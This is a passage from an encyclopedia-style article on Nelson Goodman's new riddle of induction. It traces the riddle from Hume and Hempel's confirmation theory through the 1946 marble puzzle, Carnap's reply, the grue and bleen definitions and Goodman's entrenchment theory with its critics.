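# Goodman's New Riddle of Induction: Its Original Statement, History and Reception

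## Hume, Hempel and the marble puzzle of 1946

The new riddle of induction is a puzzle about learning from experience that the American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1906–1998) first published in 1946. Goodman later coined the word "grue" for things that are either examined before a certain time and green, or not examined before then and blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so why does the evidence support "all emeralds are green" and not "all emeralds are grue"?

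Both hypotheses fit every observation to date. They differ only on the emeralds that nobody examines in time, which are green on one hypothesis and blue on the other. Almost anyone would choose between them without hesitation, but the rule behind the choice is very hard to state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) presents the difficulty as one about predicates, which are expressions such as "is green" that are true or false of things. On this account, learning by induction requires a distinction between projectible and non-projectible predicates. To project a hypothesis is to adopt it when some of its cases have turned out true, none have turned out false, and some remain unexamined. A projectible predicate is one fit for use in hypotheses that are projected.

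Goodman's first version of the riddle was about marbles, and the emeralds came only in the 1950s. He aimed it at a theory of evidence that the German-born philosopher Carl Hempel had worked out over the preceding few years, partly with Goodman's help. The theory grew out of a much older problem.

### From Hume to a logic of confirmation

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume asked what entitles people to beliefs about things they have not observed. A prediction is not a report of experience, because the event has not happened yet. It also does not follow logically from experience. Bread has nourished people up to now, but we can suppose without contradiction that tomorrow's loaf will not. Hume traced predictions to habit. People who have often seen one kind of event follow another come to expect the second when they meet the first. Critics have long complained that this explains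 why people predict as they do but not whether they are right to. It also doesn't explain which past regularities give rise to habits, and Goodman's puzzle develops from this second problem.

Hempel's question was narrower than Hume's. He wanted to know when evidence counts in favour of a hypothesis without proving it, a relation that philosophers call confirmation. Hempel (1943), in *A Purely Syntactical Definition of Confirmation*, set out to define it in purely logical terms. His model was deductive logic, in which a logician can check an argument by its form alone. "All A are B, and this is an A, so this is a B" is valid whatever A and B stand for. Hempel (1945), explaining the idea to a wider readership in *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (I.)*, thought it reasonable to ask the same of confirmation, whose criteria should contain "no reference to the specific subject-matter" of hypothesis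 or evidence. He did not expect logic to produce hypotheses from data, and observed that a scientist may get one from a dream. He thought logic could be used to judge the relation between a given hypothesis and a given body of evidence.

The French philosopher Jean Nicod had stated what many people tacitly took that relation to be. On his criterion, a black raven confirms "all ravens are black", a raven of another colour disconfirms it, and anything that is not a raven is irrelevant. But "all ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "whatever is not black is not a raven", and a green leaf is an instance of the second statement. If evidence for a statement is also evidence for any equivalent statement, as it surely should be, then a green leaf confirms that all ravens are black, a result known as the raven paradox. Hempel accepted this conclusion and argued that it seems paradoxical because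 we bring in background knowledge. Suppose someone holds a piece of ice in a colourless flame, sees no yellow, and offers this in support of "all sodium salts burn yellow". The evidence seems worthless because we already know that ice contains no sodium salt. But if an unknown substance failed to turn the flame yellow and then proved to contain no sodium salt, the same result would look like a successful test. Hempel advised judging the evidence without drawing on anything else one happens to know. He credited the basic idea of this reply to Goodman.

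A definition of confirmation also has to avoid a trap that two very natural principles set between them. One is that a hypothesis gains support when something that follows from it turns out true. The other is that whatever supports a statement supports everything that follows from that statement. Each sounds like common sense, but Hempel needed only a few lines to show that together they make every statement confirm every other. Take any evidence E and any hypothesis H, however unrelated:

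1. The statement "E and H" entails E. So E, being a true consequence of "E and H", confirms "E and H".
2. The statement "E and H" also entails H. So E, which confirms "E and H", confirms H.

Hempel (1945), in *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (II.)*, illustrated a close variant of the argument with Hooke's law, which relates the stretching of a spring to the force on it. In this variant, the report that an object is a raven would confirm "this is a raven, and Hooke's law holds", and therefore Hooke's law.

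Hempel kept the principle that evidence for a hypothesis also supports its consequences, and gave up the idea that evidence for a consequence always supports the hypothesis. He admitted that physicists treat findings that support Kepler's laws of planetary motion as support for Newton's law of gravitation, which is stronger. But in such cases, he replied, the weaker law is essentially a special case of the stronger one, whereas ravens and springs have nothing to do with each other.

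Hempel's own criterion has two steps. Evidence *directly confirms* a hypothesis if it entails what the hypothesis would amount to in a world containing only the individuals mentioned in the evidence. Suppose a report describes three objects: a black raven, a black thing that is not a raven, and a thing that is neither black nor a raven. If these were the only objects, all ravens would be black, so the report directly confirms "all ravens are black". The method also handles more complicated statements. A report about two people, e and f, directly confirms "everybody likes somebody" if it entails that e likes e or f and that f likes e or f. Evidence also *confirms* anything that follows from the hypotheses it directly confirms. This second step extends the criterion to unobserved cases, since "all ravens are black" has consequences for ravens that no report has mentioned.

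Hempel's definition avoids this problem. A report that one object is a raven does not entail what "this is a raven, and Hooke's law holds" would assert about that object, so the conjunction gets no direct support that it could pass on to Hooke's law. Hempel also required that consistent evidence never confirm two hypotheses that contradict each other, and he proved that his criterion meets this requirement. In a footnote he thanked Goodman for the suggestion from which he developed the definition.

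### Ninety-nine red marbles

Goodman (1946) raised his difficulty in *A Query on Confirmation*, a paper of barely three pages. His targets were Hempel, Rudolf Carnap, and two others who had worked on degrees of confirmation, Paul Oppenheim and Olaf Helmer. He imagined that someone had drawn a marble from a bowl on each of the ninety-nine days up to and including VE day (8 May 1945, the day of the Allied victory in Europe), and that each marble was red. Anyone would expect the next day's marble to be red too. If R stands for "is red" and the marbles are called a1, a2 and so on, the evidence is Ra1, Ra2, up to Ra99. On Hempel's criterion, this evidence directly confirms "all the marbles are R". Ra100 follows from that hypothesis, so the evidence also confirms Ra100, as common sense suggests it should.

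Let S be a predicate that applies to red marbles drawn on or before VE day, and to marbles of any colour except red drawn after that day. Each of the ninety-nine marbles is S, because each was drawn by VE day and was red. The same drawings therefore give Sa1, Sa2, up to Sa99, and by the same steps they confirm Sa100. But marble 100 is drawn after VE day, so it is S only if it is not red. The formal theory thus supports both the forecast that marble 100 will be red and the forecast that it will not, though in Goodman's words the second "gains no whit of credibility from the evidence". It is plain which of the two predicates people project. Goodman asked for a general and rigorous definition of the difference, and he used the word "projectible" in doing so.

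Goodman pointed out at once that the puzzle does not depend on mentioning a date. The numbers can serve merely as names, with no order in time, and S can mean "is red and is not a100, or is not red and is a100". The ninety-nine observed marbles are still S, and Sa100 is now equivalent to the denial of Ra100.

That version seems to conflict with Hempel's proof that consistent evidence never confirms contradictory hypotheses. The proof survives because the theories required a language's primitive predicates, those it takes as undefined, to be logically independent of one another. None of the published papers had stated this restriction, but Hempel confirmed it to Goodman in conversation. R and S are not independent, so no single language may have both as primitives. Goodman thought this helped little. A language with S and without R also meets the restriction, and in that language the evidence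 formally confirms the forecast that we would ordinarily take it to count against. Hempel wanted all defined terms eliminated before the criterion was applied, but this does not settle whether S must be spelled out as a compound. Which terms are defined depends on how someone has set up the language, and "Sa1" has the same logical form as "Ra1".

Hempel accepted that green leaves confirm a law about ravens. Two opposed forecasts from the same marble draws seem a much more serious problem, because his theory was supposed to make background knowledge unnecessary in judging the evidence. Boyce disagrees in *On the Equivalence of Goodman's and Hempel's Paradoxes*, arguing that Goodman's predicates threaten Hempel's theory no more seriously than the ravens do.

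Numerical theories of confirmation run into the same trouble, and the reason is especially clear in Carnap's. Carnap (1891–1970), a leading logical empiricist, treated the probability of a hypothesis on given evidence as a matter of logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains his measure, called c*, with a language that has one predicate, B, and names for four individuals. There are sixteen ways for the individuals to be B or not B. They fall into five groups according to how many individuals are B, and c* gives each group a probability of 1/5, divided equally among its arrangements. The single arrangement in which all four are B therefore gets 1/5, while each of the six arrangements with two B's gets 1/30. A uniform arrangement starts out more probable than any mixed one, and this makes learning possible. The probability that the second individual is B is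 1/2 at the outset and rises to 2/3 once the first has turned out to be B.

In a language with a single predicate, if n individuals all have it, the probability that the next one has it too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A language built on R therefore gives a probability of 100/101 that the hundredth marble is red, while a language built on S gives the same probability that it is S, and so not red. Worlds that are uniform in the language's vocabulary start with a higher probability, and a run of ninety-nine red marbles followed by a blue one is uniform in S. Carnap's further demand that logic treat all individuals alike doesn't change this result, because the S-language does treat them alike in its own terms.

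### The ball machine

Goodman's second example is less famous and in some ways more instructive. He credited its final form to Hempel, who constructed it after a conversation with Goodman and the logician W. V. Quine. An unfamiliar machine tosses up one ball a minute, and every third ball, and no other, is red. It seems that an observer who has watched ninety-six tosses should be very confident that the next three balls will be non-red, non-red and red.

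Suppose the observer describes the evidence toss by toss. Of the ninety-six balls, sixty-four were not red and thirty-two were. On the theory of Hempel and Oppenheim, which Goodman used for his figures, the prediction gets a degree of confirmation of

2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27,

or about 0.15. That is far too low. Suppose instead that the observer treats each run of three tosses as one scattered object, and introduces a predicate for objects whose first two parts are non-red and whose last part is red. The evidence now consists of thirty-two such objects, every one of which satisfies the predicate, and the prediction that the thirty-third will satisfy it gets the value 1. Observations and prediction are the same as before. Goodman noted that Carnap's figures would differ slightly without affecting the point. With one predicate in each language, c* gives roughly 0.146 for the description by single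 tosses and 33/34, or about 0.97, for the description in threes.

In the machine example, the contrived way of dividing up the tosses yields the sensible forecast, while the plain description by colour gives a poor one. Induction therefore can't simply stick to familiar predicates and distrust contrived ones, as the marble example might suggest it should.

Goodman thought it would be fatal to adopt a general rule that all the facts must go into the evidence, even if adding the order of the balls, which the toss-by-toss description omits, would give the right answer here. Even if the first ninety-six colours had followed no pattern, an observer could treat the whole sequence as one large object and describe its arrangement exactly. The hypothesis that the next ninety-six tosses will repeat that arrangement ball for ball would then have a degree of confirmation of 1. Worse, a complete description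 would include the date of each toss, and dates never recur, so there would be nothing left to repeat. People do project patterns from the past, but they select which ones by practical criteria which, Goodman wrote, "so far seem to have escaped discovery and formulation". He still saw value in the theories, which supplied an apparatus to apply to projectible predicates once somebody had found out which predicates those are.

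### Carnap's answer

Carnap replied in 1947 in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, which printed Goodman's rejoinder in the same issue. MacBride (2021) reconstructs the exchange in *Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis on Metaphysics*. Carnap's strategy was to set requirements for the language before applying any inductive logic to it. The primitive predicates still had to be logically independent, but they also had to stand for simple properties, which cannot be broken down into components. The language also had to be complete, meaning able to express every purely qualitative property and relation.

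Carnap's argument relied mainly on simplicity. He held that a particular shade of blue is simple but that being a dog is complex, because people who recognise dogs without analysis can still supply one if pressed. He also classed being a raven, a house or milk as complex, along with Goodman's S. He answered the rival language that Goodman had built on S alone by ruling that S could not serve as a primitive, even in a language with a single short word for it.

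He then sorted properties into three kinds. A purely qualitative property, such as a shade of colour, can be expressed without naming any individual thing or position. A purely positional property, such as being at a certain place in a series, involves only names of things or positions. Mixed properties combine the two, like being red and not being at that place. Carnap tentatively proposed that all purely qualitative properties are projectible, and perhaps no others. He was certain that purely positional properties are not projectible and was inclined to think the same of mixed ones, though he thought the question needed more work. S is mixed in both of Goodman's versions, since one refers to VE day and the other to marble 100. The proposal therefore gives the right result for the marbles, but only for someone who can already tell which properties are simple.

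Goodman objected that the notion of a simple property is obscure. He compared asking whether a property is analysable to asking whether a body is in motion. A passenger is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the track, and it makes no sense to ask which is so absolutely. Analysis likewise requires what Goodman called "a sphere of reference and a method of analysis". Carnap conceded a good deal in his 1948 reply. He confessed to "a rather uneasy feeling" about absolute simplicity and absolute completeness, and hoped that somebody would find a way to replace them with relative concepts of the usual kind.

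MacBride concludes that Carnap, the best-known opponent of metaphysics in analytic philosophy, had slipped into it here. If simplicity were only a feature of languages, a language with one word for S would make S simple, and Carnap could not have insisted on analysing it no matter what. In his 1948 reply Carnap hoped to exchange absolute concepts for relative ones, which also suggests that he had been using absolute ones. The position conflicts, too, with his 1936 claim that the choice of primitive predicates is a matter of convention. MacBride's reading is persuasive as an account of what the 1947 argument needs, although Carnap put the requirements forward with evident reluctance and said little in their defence except that they were clear enough for many practical purposes. Goodman later argued, more famously, that whether a predicate is qualitative depends on the language one starts from.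 MacBride thinks this argument less telling than the complaint about simplicity, because a speaker can define "green" by means of other words without showing that green is a complex property.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap treated the puzzle in posthumously published work as a practical choice between two linguistic frameworks for inductive reasoning, one whose primitive predicates are purely descriptive and one that also admits mixed predicates like Goodman's. This approach suits his general philosophy better than his earlier appeal to absolute simplicity. Goodman's question remains, but it is now about what makes the framework with "red" the better choice.

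According to Salmon's *Note on Russell's anticipations*, Bertrand Russell's *Human Knowledge* (1948) discusses essentially the same problem. Goodman's note came two years earlier, but Salmon thinks the two discovered the problem independently. He adds that Russell, unlike Goodman, also offered a solution, which Salmon considers satisfactory, and that Goodman shows no awareness of its relevance to his own puzzle in his later book on the subject.

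## Grue and bleen in the London lectures of 1953

Goodman first presented the emerald example in a lecture in London in May 1953. He had returned to induction through his work on counterfactual conditionals, statements such as "if this wire had been copper, it would have conducted electricity". He had abandoned a 1944 manuscript and lectured on counterfactuals in 1946, but he could not say what distinguished the generalisations that support such statements from those that do not. An invitation from the University of London gave him the occasion to try again. Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1983), the fourth edition of the resulting book, dates the three lectures to 21, 26 and 28 May.

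The opening lecture dealt with dispositions, such as solubility. People call a lump of sugar soluble even if it never gets wet, extending to it what they have learned from lumps that did dissolve. Goodman remarked at the end of the lecture that this step looks much like the step from past cases to future ones. He therefore gave the next lecture, *The New Riddle of Induction*, to induction, and kept his own solution, which depends on the past use of predicates, for the last.

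Sources date the book to either 1954 or 1955, and both dates are right because there were two editions. A review published by the Royal Institute of Philosophy, *Fact, Fiction and Forecast* (1956), lists a 1954 edition from the University of London's Athlone Press. The New York Public Library's copy of Goodman's *Fact, fiction and forecast* (1955) is the Harvard University Press edition. Both editions have 126 pages. The first chapter is the 1946 lecture, and the other three are the London lectures.

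### What it takes to justify a prediction

Goodman began with Hume because he thought critics had long misjudged Hume by complaining that he explained predictions without justifying them. Writers who tried to supply the justification typically appealed to a law of the Uniformity of Nature, which they then had to justify. Some gave up on justifying the law and called it an indispensable assumption. Goodman found it odd to support modest predictions with an assumption far more sweeping than any of them.

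Goodman asked what a successful justification of induction would look like. If it had to show how we know that certain predictions will come true, it would be impossible, because we don't know this. If it had to sort true predictions from false ones in advance, it would require foresight rather than philosophy. Asking only that predictions be probable does not help much. If "probable" refers to future frequencies, such as how often a die will land on six, then a claim about probability is itself a prediction. If it has nothing to do with what happens later, it is unclear why a probable prediction is better justified than an improbable one.

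Goodman found a better model in deduction. We justify a deductive argument by showing that it follows valid rules, whether or not its conclusion is true. Goodman thought that the rules themselves are valid if they agree with the deductive inferences that people actually make and accept. He said that this answer "lies much nearer the surface" than those of philosophers who derive the rules from self-evident axioms or from the nature of the human mind. We change a rule if it permits an inference that we are unwilling to accept, and we give up an inference if it breaks a rule that we are unwilling to change. Goodman admitted that this is circular but called the circle virtuous, because we use each to correct the other. John Rawls named this method "reflective equilibrium" in 1971, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

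Goodman applied the same account to induction. A prediction is justified if it conforms to valid inductive rules, and the rules are valid if they accurately codify the inductive inferences that people accept. The philosopher's job is then much like defining a word already in use. A definition of "tree" has to cover the things that everyone calls trees and leave out the things that nobody does, and can then settle doubtful cases. A definition can also occasionally overrule usage, as when zoologists defined "fish" to exclude whales. Similarly, the rules of induction start from accepted practice but can sometimes overrule it.

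Goodman's comparison of induction with deduction does not assure us that induction will go on working. He replied that nobody can give such an assurance, and that we ordinarily accept a valid deduction without asking for a further justification of logic. He conceded that the comparison is weaker in another respect, because logicians have highly developed rules of deduction, while the inductive rules still had to be written down. The best-known ones, those of John Stuart Mill, "hardly rank with Aristotle's rules of the syllogism".

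On this view Hume was working on the right problem. He tried to describe the circumstances in which people make the predictions they normally accept as valid, and for Goodman such a description, if accurate, *is* a definition of valid induction. But Goodman found Hume's account imprecise, because Hume traced valid predictions to habits that past regularities produce, and some regularities produce no habit. Goodman pointed out that every word his audience had heard so far came before the last sentence of the lecture. That regularity had no exceptions, yet it led nobody to expect that every word still to come would also precede the last sentence. "Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere", he said, so a rule for following past regularities is useless unless it specifies which ones.

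### Copper wires and third sons

The same gap appears in the theory of confirmation. Goodman first distinguished confirmation from a looser kind of support. His example was a statement that joins three unrelated claims: that 8497 is prime, that the far side of the moon is flat, and that Elizabeth I was crowned on a Tuesday. Establishing one claim supports the whole statement in the looser sense, because only two claims are left to settle, but it does not make either of those two more credible. An instance confirms a hypothesis only when it lends the hypothesis some credibility that carries over to other instances.

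Observing that one piece of copper conducts electricity makes it more credible that other pieces do, so the observation confirms "all copper conducts electricity". But finding that one man in a lecture room is a third son gives no reason to think that the man beside him is one too, so it does not confirm "all men now in this room are third sons". The two hypotheses have the same logical form and generalise their evidence in the same way. Hempel's criterion assesses a hypothesis as if the observed individuals were the only ones, and so counts both as confirmed.

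Goodman called a general statement lawlike if its instances can confirm it. A lawlike statement need not be true or scientifically important. He called other generalisations accidental. The difference also bears on the counterfactuals he had started with. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the law that copper conducts electricity supports the claim that an object would conduct electricity if it were copper. But even if every man in a room is a third son, it does not follow that another man would have been a third son if he had walked in.

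Goodman used the example of the emeralds to show that this defect was much too serious to repair by excluding a few odd cases.

### The definitions

Let *t* be some fixed time. The two invented predicates are:

- x is **grue** if x is examined before *t* and is green, or is not examined before *t* and is blue.
- x is **bleen** if x is examined before *t* and is blue, or is not examined before *t* and is green.

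Goodman defined grue for all things. In the lecture he defined bleen only for emeralds, but later writers use the general version, which is the natural companion to his definition of grue. "Not examined before *t*" covers both things first examined after *t* and things never examined.

Suppose that *t* is 1 January 2036, and consider three emeralds, each of which keeps one colour throughout its existence:

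| Emerald | Green? | Grue? | Bleen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, examined in 2020 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Green, never examined before *t* | Yes | No | Yes |
| Blue, never examined before *t* | No | Yes | No |

These entries can all be correct without any emerald changing colour. The stone examined in 2020 is green and grue, and it will still be both if a jeweller takes it out of a drawer in 2040, because it was examined before 2036. Many people remember grue as the colour of something that turns from green to blue at a certain moment, which fits a different definition that some later authors adopted. On Goodman's definition, "all emeralds are grue" implies that emeralds nobody examines before 2036 are blue. If emeralds keep their colours, those stones are already blue while still in the rock.

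Suppose a gemologist has examined many emeralds before *t*, found them all green, and recorded the date of each examination in a notebook. A stone examined before *t* is grue if and only if it is green, so the gemologist could replace "green" with "grue" in every entry without recording anything false or losing any information. The original entries confirm "all emeralds are green", and by the same criterion the rewritten entries confirm "all emeralds are grue". These hypotheses conflict over any emerald that nobody examines until after *t*. The first implies that it is green, while the second implies that it is blue, because a stone not examined before *t* is grue only if it is blue.

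Strictly, the two general hypotheses are compatible, since both would be true if people examined every emerald before *t* and all of them were green. They conflict if even one emerald is not examined before *t*, and predictions are about such emeralds.

Goodman noted that the argument is substantially the one he had given in 1946. The marble predicate led to the prediction that the next marble would not be red, whereas grue leads to the prediction of a particular colour, blue. This change is more significant than it looks, because other colours would work as well as blue in the construction.

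### How to confirm anything

Any other property could replace "blue" in the definition. With "red", the same observations confirm that later emeralds will be red, and "made of glass" would work just as well. Goodman also varied the subject of the hypothesis. He introduced the word "emerose", which applies to emeralds examined before *t* and to roses examined later. Every emerose examined so far is a green emerald, and so is grue, which confirms "all emeroses are grue". But emeroses examined after *t* are roses, and anything first examined after *t* is grue only if it is blue. The gemologist's observations of green emeralds therefore confirm that roses examined later will be blue. Goodman noted that philosophers had paid little attention to this kind of problem in the subject of a hypothesis, and that it is no easier to deal with there than in the predicate.

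Both examples follow a pattern that works for any prediction whatever:

1. Suppose that everything examined so far is green. Pick any single object b that nobody has examined, and any property Q.
2. Define a predicate P, so that x is P if x is something other than b and is green, or is b and has Q.
3. Everything examined so far is P, because all of it is green and none of it is b. By the criterion, this confirms "everything is P".
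4. It follows that b is P, and b can be P only by having Q. The evidence therefore confirms that b has Q.

If b is the first snowflake of next winter and Q is the property of being black, green emeralds confirm that the snowflake will be black. Like Goodman's second marble predicate, P does not mention time. The predicate must only distinguish the examined cases from the case to be predicted, which is always possible because a prediction concerns something outside the evidence.

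Goodman claimed that a definition of confirmation with no test for lawlikeness lets any body of data "confirm" any prediction at all, but he illustrated the claim without proving it. Becker (1977) pointed this out in *The General Form Of The New Riddle Of Induction* and supplied the missing argument, concluding that Goodman was right. He also meant the argument to show what is essential to building a predicate like grue.

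This made the theory's problem much more serious, because it brought back the result that every statement confirms every other, which Hempel had introduced his criterion partly to escape. Goodman compared the theory to a rule that the area of a plane figure is half its base times its height, with no mention of which figures the rule applies to. The rule is correct for triangles, but only someone who already knows that can use it safely.

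### Undeclared evidence and forbidden words

Goodman then considered the solutions that seemed easiest. He rejected one that treated the difficulty like the raven paradox, where the odd result comes from background knowledge that we use without declaring it, and disappears once we add that knowledge to the evidence and apply the criterion again. Here, the background knowledge is that samples of one material usually agree in conductivity, while men at a lecture usually differ in how many older brothers they have. But however many reports we add about iron, rubber and the men in other lecture rooms, the criterion gives the same result for the hypothesis about third sons, because none of those reports concerns a man in this room.

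A more promising suggestion, Goodman thought, was that the extra evidence works indirectly. Facts about iron and rubber make it credible that each material is uniform in conductivity, and this could be what makes the hypothesis about copper lawlike. Facts about other audiences count against any similar uniformity among the men in a room. Goodman tested the suggestion with two further hypotheses. Evidence that all iron conducts electricity makes "all zirconium conducts electricity" a better candidate for confirmation but does nothing for "all the objects on my desk conduct electricity". Iron and zirconium both fall under the broad hypothesis that things of the same material agree in conductivity. But iron and the objects on the desk also fall under a broad hypothesis, that things agree in conductivity if they are all of the same material or all on one desk. The difference is that evidence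 about one class carries over to other classes under the first broad hypothesis but not under the second. In other words, the first is lawlike and the second is not, which is the distinction the suggestion was supposed to explain.

The most popular remedy was to require that laws be completely general, since accidental generalisations tend to concern a particular place, time or thing, such as this room or that desk. Goodman argued that no rule about vocabulary can enforce this requirement. A ban on hypotheses that name a time or place does not exclude "all emeralds are grue", which names neither. Even the hypothesis about the men in this room passes if someone coins a single word that applies to exactly those men.

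Goodman showed that the rule fails in one of two ways if it also takes into account the statements logically equivalent to a hypothesis. If it excludes a hypothesis only when *all* its equivalents name a time, place or thing, it excludes nothing, because a newly coined word can always replace the name. If it excludes a hypothesis when *any* of its equivalents contains such a name, it excludes everything, even "All grass is green", which is equivalent to "all grass in London or elsewhere is green".

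### The symmetry of green and grue

That left Carnap's proposal to admit only purely qualitative predicates, those that involve no reference to a particular thing, place or time. Its defenders could no longer rely on which names appear in equivalent expressions, since they would run into the London grass problem again. They had to hold that anyone can tell whether a predicate is qualitative, at least if it is simple enough, by considering its meaning. "Grue" looks like an easy case, because its meaning seems plainly to involve the time *t*, unlike that of "green".

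Goodman replied by imagining that someone starts from the other pair of words. Such a person can define the familiar colours as follows:

- x is **green** if x is examined before *t* and is grue, or is not examined before *t* and is bleen.
- x is **blue** if x is examined before *t* and is bleen, or is not examined before *t* and is grue.

The table shows this. The emerald examined in 2020 is grue, so by the new definition it is green. The green emerald not examined before *t* is bleen, which also makes it green. The third stone is unexamined and grue, so it is blue. The new definitions have the same form as the original pair, since swapping "green" with "grue" and "blue" with "bleen" throughout turns each set into the other. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could therefore complain that "green" is a contrived word with a date hidden in it. Goodman concluded that being qualitative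 is "an entirely relative matter" that depends on which words a speaker starts from.

The symmetry rules out only one explanation of why "green" is a better guide to the future than "grue", namely that the definition of "grue" mentions a time. A speaker who starts with "grue" and "bleen" has to mention a time to define "green", so which predicate fails the test depends on the speaker's starting point, and the test gives no reason to prefer either one. Readers sometimes suppose that the symmetry establishes more than this, but Goodman did not claim that the two predicates are equally good guides. He said in the same passage that he recognised "green" and "blue" as well-behaved and "grue" and "bleen" as ill-behaved.

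The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a stronger conclusion, that the two languages match in all their syntactic and semantic properties, so that no syntactic or semantic criterion could separate the good predicates from the bad. The exchange of words makes this convincing for syntax, but whether it holds for semantics depends on how much one counts as meaning. Perhaps people can sort stones into green and blue by sight alone, but could sort them into grue and bleen only if they also knew when each stone was first examined. Perhaps green things resemble one another in a way that grue things do not. The definitions are compatible with both suggestions but support neither. The difference could still lie in perception, in nature, or in the history of the words, and Goodman went on to look for it in the history.

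Goodman also answered people who asked why the problem mattered when nobody makes predictions with "grue". He agreed that, in a sense, people need only a theory that works for the hypotheses they normally use. But in that sense they don't need a theory of induction at all, since scientists and everyone else get along well enough without one. Anyone who does want a theory can't excuse its absurd results by promising to avoid them in practice. Goodman thought of his odd predicates as "clinically pure cases" of a widespread disorder that is usually harder to see.

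Goodman named this difficulty the new riddle of induction and presented it as the last of three questions. Philosophers had first asked why a positive instance of a hypothesis gives any grounds for predicting further instances. Hempel and others had then asked what a positive instance is. The remaining question was which hypotheses are confirmed by their positive instances.

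## Entrenchment and the first replies, 1954–1975

Goodman gave his own answer in the last of the London lectures. He thought that anyone choosing between "green" and "grue" can consider not only the emeralds and the meanings of the two words, but also the record of which words people have used in making predictions over thousands of years. Hume had explained predictions by what recurs in experience, to which Goodman added what recurs in language.

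People have often projected "green", for leaves, copper salts and unripe fruit, but have hardly ever projected "grue". Goodman called the standing that a predicate gains from such projections its entrenchment. He counted only uses in hypotheses that people adopted before examining every case, a distinction he admitted was inexact, so frequent use alone does not entrench a predicate. *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (Dorst 2014) points out that entrenchment strictly belongs to the class of things a word picks out, not to the word. The French *vert* applies to the same things as "green", so French predictions about green things add to the entrenchment of "green", and a newly coined synonym would immediately be just as entrenched.

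### One rule instead of three

Goodman used the record of past projections only when the evidence did not decide between conflicting hypotheses. He called a hypothesis supported if it has positive instances, violated if it has a negative one, and exhausted if no cases remain to examine. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" are both supported, unviolated and unexhausted. They conflict if any emerald is not examined before *t*.

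To compare them, Goodman looked at the predicate in the antecedent (here "emerald") and the one in the consequent ("green" or "grue"). A hypothesis is better entrenched than another if it has a much better entrenched predicate in one position and one at least as well entrenched in the other. It *overrides* a conflicting hypothesis if it is the better entrenched of the two and does not itself conflict with a still better entrenched one. Call two hypotheses rivals if they conflict and are both supported, unviolated and unexhausted. The definitions in the 1973 edition of Goodman's book, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, then come to this:

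- A hypothesis is **projectible** if it is supported, unviolated and unexhausted, and some hypothesis overrides each of its rivals.
- It is **unprojectible** if it is unsupported, violated or exhausted, or if another hypothesis overrides it.
- It is **nonprojectible** if it has a rival and nothing overrides either of them.

The two emerald hypotheses share an antecedent, and "green" is much better entrenched than "grue", so the green hypothesis overrides the grue one, which is unprojectible. The third category covers deadlocks. Suppose every hoofed animal examined so far eats plants and every sharp-toothed one eats meat, but some unexamined animal has both hooves and sharp teeth. If the predicates are about equally entrenched, the record gives no reason to project either hypothesis.

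The first edition had three rules for this. Goodman later reduced them to two, and in 1973 to one. The single rule came from joint work by Goodman, Robert Schwartz and Israel Scheffler, published in 1970. It compares whole hypotheses, so it can deal with an odd predicate in either the antecedent or the consequent. Howard Kahane had already published counterexamples in *Philosophy of Science* in 1965, some to the whole theory and some to parts of it, and Ackermann (1966) continued the discussion there.

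Donald Davidson's *Emeroses by Other Names* (1966) presents a hypothesis with odd predicates in both its antecedent and its consequent, "all emeroses are gred". Emeroses are emeralds examined before *t* and roses examined later. A thing is gred if it is examined before *t* and green, or not examined before *t* and red. The example assumes that all roses are red. Anyone who believes this, and that all emeralds are green, has to accept the hypothesis. Davidson took the case to show that predicates unsuitable for pairing with ordinary ones may suit each other. Goodman replied that a hypothesis can be credible without its own instances making it so. Every emerose examined before *t* is a green emerald, and green emeralds give no reason to expect red roses. That reason comes from red roses people have already seen, which are not emeroses.

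That reply is convincing, but it does not seem to follow from the 1973 rule. "All emeroses are green" conflicts with Davidson's hypothesis and is better entrenched, but does not override it, because "all emeroses are green" also conflicts with the still better entrenched "all roses are red". "All roses are red" agrees with Davidson's hypothesis about every later rose. Since nothing overrides Davidson's hypothesis and "all roses are red" overrides its rivals, the definitions make Davidson's hypothesis projectible. The rule therefore selects a hypothesis that is reasonable to believe, whereas Goodman set out to find the hypotheses that are confirmed by their instances.

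### Luck and new words

Many readers objected that entrenchment is an accident of history. If earlier generations had happened to project "grue", then by the same rule we ought now to predict blue emeralds. Goodman accepted that the choice of predicates could be accidental, and wrote in 1972 of "chance choices sanctified by habit". But he denied that we have been lucky to entrench the right predicates. On his view, the predicates are right because they are entrenched, and there is no earlier standard of rightness.

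Dorst explains the disagreement by separating the task of marking off acceptable inductions from the task of justifying them in some stronger sense. On Goodman's view of justification, completing the first task completes the second, but most of his critics wanted a stronger justification. A community that had always projected "grue" would be badly surprised at *t* if emeralds stayed green, and it could not have foreseen this from the history of its vocabulary. Goodman's theory offers no assurance that our own vocabulary is safer, and he had said from the start that nobody could give one.

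The other common objection is that a rule that favours old predicates must obstruct science, which constantly needs new ones. Goodman had two replies. First, an unfamiliar predicate is at a disadvantage only when it conflicts with a better entrenched one, so a term for a newly discovered property may face no such conflict. Second, a new predicate can inherit entrenchment from a related one. In his example, nobody has projected anything about the marbles in bag B before, but people have often projected hypotheses about bagfuls, and the marbles in bag B are one bagful. If each of the other bags in the stack has turned out to hold marbles of a single colour, then a few red marbles from bag B give good reason to expect that the rest are red.

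The wider hypothesis, that every bagful in the stack is uniform in colour, resembles the broad hypotheses about materials that Goodman had considered in the previous lecture. Those failed to explain lawlikeness, because a broad hypothesis could help only if it was itself lawlike. Now he could first use entrenchment to exclude the ones that were not.

Entrenchment attaches to classes, as Dorst notes, so to judge it from past use we have to know which class past speakers meant by "green". Everything they called "green" before *t* was also grue, so their use of the word fits either class, and the claim that they were projecting green things rather than grue ones already relies on an interpretation. Dorst thinks this undermines the theory on Goodman's own terms, since Goodman denied that anything apart from past use distinguishes the two classes. The theory's defenders held out for a long time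 against other attacks. Creath (1978), in *A Query on Entrenchment*, wrote that Goodman and his associates had defended it "ingeniously against repeated and varied attacks", though he thought one obstacle to applying it remained.

### Barker and Achinstein's other grue

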